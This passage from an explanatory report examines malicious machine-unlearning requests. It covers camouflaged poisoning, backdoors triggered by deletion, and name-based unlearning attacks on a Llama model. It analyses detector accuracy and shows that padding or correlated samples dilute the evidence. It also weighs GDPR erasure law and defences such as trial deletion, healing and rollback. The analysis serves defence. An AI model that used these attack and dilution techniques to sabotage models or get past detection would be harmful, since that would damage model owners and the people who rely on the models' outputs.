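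MAGE does not prevent the attack through unnamed entities, because that attacker already submits only names. The set of neighbouring subjects might protect some victims, but it consists of subjects the model mentions alongside the requested name. A damaged entity can overlap with that name inside the model without appearing beside it in an answer. Neither paper tests the other's method, so it is unknown how much the set would protect victims, if at all.

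Restricting who may submit a name would probably help more than restricting the format. The attackers in the experiments could choose from 10,000 to 100,000 entities. On Llama, one chosen name lowered the score for a targeted social group by 0.117, and sixteen lowered it by 0.417. If the provider accepted a name only from the person or company it belongs to, most attackers could submit only one name, and it would rarely overlap with their target.

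## How accurate must a detector be, and what should follow a flag?

Suppose the skin company receives 10,000 unlearning requests, 10 of them malicious. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest requests will flag 8 malicious requests and 999 honest ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is malicious, so a flag alone is a poor reason to refuse anyone.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

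Before any check, the odds that a request is malicious are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. With a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the multiplier is 0.8/0.1 = 8, which gives odds of 8 to 999. For half the flags to be right, the multiplier has to be 999. If the detector still catches 80% of attacks, its false alarm rate must fall to about 0.08%. At a 1% false alarm rate, only about 7% of flags would be right.

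Calibrating a detector to such a low rate takes a lot of computation. The output-shift test described earlier needs 1,249 benign comparison deletions for a false alarm rate of 0.08%. Jasiorski and colleagues needed 1,539 seconds to retrain a CIFAR-10 model. At that speed, 1,249 retraining runs in a row would take 22 days, and the company would have to repeat them whenever the model changed.

The share of one malicious request in a thousand is an assumption, since nobody seems to have published a count. The number of requests matters too. Data protection authorities questioned 764 public bodies and companies for the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Most had received no erasure request in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. These figures cover all kinds of personal data, not only data in trained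 models. An organisation with ten requests a year and a 10% false alarm rate gets about one false flag a year, which an employee can easily look into.

False alarms may also affect mostly certain groups of people. Seven authorities noted that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians were overrepresented among requesters. If the skin company's detector tends to flag rare conditions, it will repeatedly delay requests from the same groups of patients.

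### What an AUROC of 0.812 means at low false alarm rates

Zhang and colleagues' score for disagreement between sub-models had an average AUROC of 0.812 on single samples. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, this puts the averages of honest and malicious samples d ≈ 1.25 standard deviations apart. The detection rate is then

detection rate = Φ(d − z)

where z is the distance of the threshold above the honest average, in standard deviations. A false alarm rate of 1% requires z = 2.33, and the detector catches only 14% of malicious samples. At 0.08%, z is 3.16 and the detection rate is 3%. To catch 80%, the defender would have to accept a false alarm rate of 34%.

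Averaging over a request helps because n independent samples multiply d by √n, as before. With ten camouflage photographs, the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.08% rises from 3% to 79%, almost exactly what the example above required.

The gain shrinks if the samples are correlated. If every pair of scores within a request has correlation ρ, then n samples are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

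independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, which might result from one contributor using the same camera and lighting throughout, forty photographs are worth about 4.5. Even a very large request could never be worth more than 1/ρ = 5.

Padding the request with ordinary photographs has a similar effect. If k of the n photographs are camouflage, the average moves only k/n as far as it would if all of them were, and the request gives as much evidence as k²/n camouflage photographs would alone. Ten hidden among thirty ordinary ones give as much evidence as 10²/40 = 2.5.

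| Request | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 0.08% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 camouflage photograph | 14% | 3% |
| 4, independent | 57% | 26% |
| 10, independent | 95% | 79% |
| 40, independent | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| 40, correlation 0.2 | 63% | 31% |
| 10 with 30 ordinary ones, independent | 36% | 12% |

The last column is less reliable because it depends on the most unusual honest request in 1,250. Real scores may not follow a bell curve that far from the mean, and one clinic with badly lit photographs could produce several extreme averages. A company would have to set the threshold from records of honest requests, separately for small and large requests.

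### When may a provider refuse?

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right to have personal data about themselves erased "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. One ground is that they have withdrawn their consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. The exceptions cover matters such as freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, research and legal claims. None mentions protecting a model's accuracy, though a company that suspects an attack might argue that it needs to keep the photographs as evidence for a legal claim.

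The right covers only data about the requester. An attacker who planted pictures of road signs would have no obvious claim under Article 17, but one who planted photographs of his own skin might. If the company reasonably doubts the requester's identity, it may ask for more information to confirm it.

Article 12 of the same regulation gives an organisation one month to tell the requester what it has done. The organisation can extend this by two months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, but it must explain the delay within the first month. It may refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if it can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because it is repetitive. If it takes no action, it must give the requester its reasons and explain how to complain.

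A detector's score is much weaker evidence of malice than the public threat described in *Manifestly unfounded and excessive requests*, guidance on law-enforcement processing from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. In that example, a person announces online that they will send a company a deletion request every day until it fires an employee. The company has answered the first request and refuses the later ones.

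Even a first request for access to personal data can be excessive if the company shows that the person made it to create artificial grounds for compensation, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice. In that case, a man subscribed to an optician's newsletter, asked for access to his data 13 days later, and claimed at least €1,000 when the optician refused. The optician pointed to reports that he regularly did this to other companies. Relevant circumstances include whether the person had to supply the data, why they supplied it, and how soon the request followed.

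Someone who plants camouflage images also supplies data in order to make a later request, but the case concerned access and compensation, not erasure and sabotage. The rule on excessive requests covers both access and erasure, so a company could cite the ruling by analogy, but it would still have to prove intent. Output probabilities could not help prove it, though evidence such as linked accounts or messages about the plan could.

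### What is unsettled about trained models

It is not always clear whether a request to erase personal data applies to the model itself. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data can't be assumed to be anonymous. Its parameters may retain information about people, and the model is not anonymous if someone could extract that information by means they are reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to decide this case by case.

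If the skin classifier is anonymous, the company could perhaps delete the stored photographs and leave the model unchanged. That would prevent attacks that exploit a faulty approximate update, but it would not reliably stop camouflaged poisoning, because the camouflage would be missing the next time the company trained a model on its remaining data.

If the classifier is not anonymous, it is unclear whether an approximate update would count as erasure or whether the company would have to retrain. The EDPB opinion lists possible safeguards for developers who rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for using personal data. One is to let people report that a model repeats their data, so that the developer can assess unlearning techniques. Another is to grant erasure even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies. A company that grants erasure voluntarily may have more freedom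 to set conditions, but strict conditions would make the safeguard less convincing.

The deadline for erasure is also an open question. The EDPB report on erasure lists "without undue delay" as needing further guidance for back-ups, where organisations often wait for old copies to be overwritten. Saved versions of a model raise a similar problem.

### Responses short of refusal

A company can run further checks before its deadline. The EDPB report suggests restricting the use of data while an organisation decides whether to grant a request. The skin company could, for example, keep the forty photographs out of new training. Whether it would also have to stop using the existing classifier depends on what the model contains, which is unsettled.

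| Response | Attacks it can stop | Attacks it can miss | What an honest requester loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Requests for other people's data, visible triggers, linked accounts | Planted images that look ordinary | Time, and some privacy because a reviewer sees the photographs |
| Trial deletion on a copy | Large losses of accuracy, and changes on inputs the company probes | Backdoors whose trigger is not in the probe set; leaks about other people's data | Time |
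| Replacing submitted data with the closest stored record | Altered or foreign samples | Planted camouflage, and harmful choices of genuine records | Little, if the match is correct |
| Limiting or repairing the update | Damage from approximate unlearning | Backdoors whose poison stays in the data | Possibly part of the deletion |
| Rolling back | Further harm from an attack that someone has noticed | Harm already done, including leaked data | The deletion, until the company repeats it |

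It makes sense to start with whatever burdens honest requesters least, which is usually replacing the submitted data. A flagged request could then go to a trial deletion and, if the result also looks suspicious, to a reviewer. Suppose each of three checks catches 80% of attacks and has a 10% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent. About 5 of the 10 malicious requests and 10 of the 9,990 honest ones will then fail all three, and a reviewer could examine those 15 closely. But three scores calculated from the same probabilities would tend to be wrong about the same requests, so at least one check should use other evidence, such as account histories.

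Sending every flag straight to a reviewer would be slow, since the 1,007 flags in the opening example would take about 250 hours at 15 minutes each. But automatically refusing every flagged request would repeat a mistake described in the EDPB report, which found that some organisations applied exceptions automatically, without assessing each case. The report recommends involving legal or compliance staff when an organisation refuses or postpones a request.

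A trial deletion should compare probabilities as well as labels, because the attack by Qian and colleagues changes confidence without changing the predicted labels. The company may also need to run the trial several times. The 61.7% accuracy given earlier for Fisher unlearning of 25 deer photographs is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 27.9 percentage points, so one trial could show severe damage and another fairly little. If accuracy collapses, the company should first try a better unlearning method, since the requester may have done nothing wrong. There seems to be no published test of trial deletions as a defence against malicious requests.

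In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang and colleagues proposed replacing the submitted photograph with the closest match among the stored ones. This also suits the law, which concerns the data the company holds. The company should search only the requester's own records, because otherwise the closest match might be another patient's photograph and the company would unlearn the wrong one. For language models, Li and colleagues go further and accept only a name, partly because inspecting a submitted forget set may not expose a stealthy attack. Replacing the photographs makes no difference to the attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* if the unaltered images submitted are already among the requester's stored records.

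### Limiting and repairing the damage

The simplest way to limit an update is to apply only part of it. If unlearning would change the parameters by Δθ, the company could use

θ_new = θ + λΔθ

and choose the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the loss of accuracy acceptable. The federated defence described in the previous sections does something similar when it scales down unusually large updates. An honest person whose photographs strongly influenced the model might then get only half of the requested change, even though her request is the one where deletion matters most.

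In the repair method that Jasiorski and colleagues call healing, the company instead carries out the whole update and then trains the model a little more, partly on spare samples similar to the deleted ones. The company can draw the spares from a random reserve, or it can choose a "twin" in advance for each important training sample, which requires much more data.

In the experiments, they trained on 70% of the data and kept 30% as a reserve. They removed 25 images of one class, then repaired the damaged model by training it on the retain set, either alone or with similar images from the reserve. The short repair took one epoch, and the longer one took half as many epochs as the original training, rounded up. The table gives the best accuracy in each case.

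| Data and unlearning method | Retrained model | Before repair | After one epoch | After longer repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fisher | 98.87% | 84.36% | 98.73% | 98.98% |
| MNIST, influence | 98.87% | 90.16% | 98.97% | 99.03% |
| CIFAR-10, Fisher | 90.97% | 66.76% | 90.13% | 91.41% |
| CIFAR-10, influence | 90.97% | 80.33% | 90.95% | 91.21% |
| AFHQ, Fisher | 99.40% | 96.87% | 99.47% | 99.67% |
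| AFHQ, influence | 99.40% | 91.67% | 99.67% | 99.73% |

The repair clearly works, but the similar images may not be the reason. Jasiorski and colleagues note that adding them gave the best final result in four of the six cases. But four of the five repair setups for MNIST and CIFAR-10 used similar images, as did three of the four for AFHQ. If all the setups were equally good, those with similar images would still give the best result in four or five cases by chance.

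Results were also mixed for the MNIST model whose accuracy had fallen to 11.71% after influence unlearning. After one epoch, the best repair with similar images reached 74.73%, compared with 65.70% for randomly chosen images. After five epochs, the random images did better, reaching 92.65% compared with 87.73% for similar images.

Jasiorski and colleagues also claim that healing protects exact unlearning methods especially well, but they report repairing only models damaged by an approximate method. They also did not test healing against a camouflaged backdoor. If an attacker plants near-copies of one picture, the spare image most similar to a deleted camouflage image could be one of the poisoned copies, and training on it might strengthen the backdoor.

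An honest requester has a further reason for concern, because replacing her photograph with a very similar one can restore some of what the model had learned from hers. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a use of healing that satisfies formal unlearning requirements without really removing the knowledge. A regulator probably would not accept that as erasure. Repairing the model with the retain set alone avoids adding a substitute, and in these tests it often worked about as well.

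### Rolling back

If harm appears only after the new model is in service, the company can restore the old one. This would make a camouflaged backdoor inactive again, because the old model was trained with the camouflage data included. But it wouldn't undo the wrong answers already given or take back other people's data that an attacker had already inferred, as in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*.

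The old model also carries the influence of every photograph deleted since the company saved it. If 200 honest people have had their data removed since then, a rollback reverses those deletions. The EDPB report says that organisations should keep track of erasure requests and, as far as possible, reapply them when they restore a system from a back-up after a security incident. The skin company would need a similar log, and it would have to repeat only the honest deletions. If it can't tell which request caused the harm, it may have to test them one at a time.
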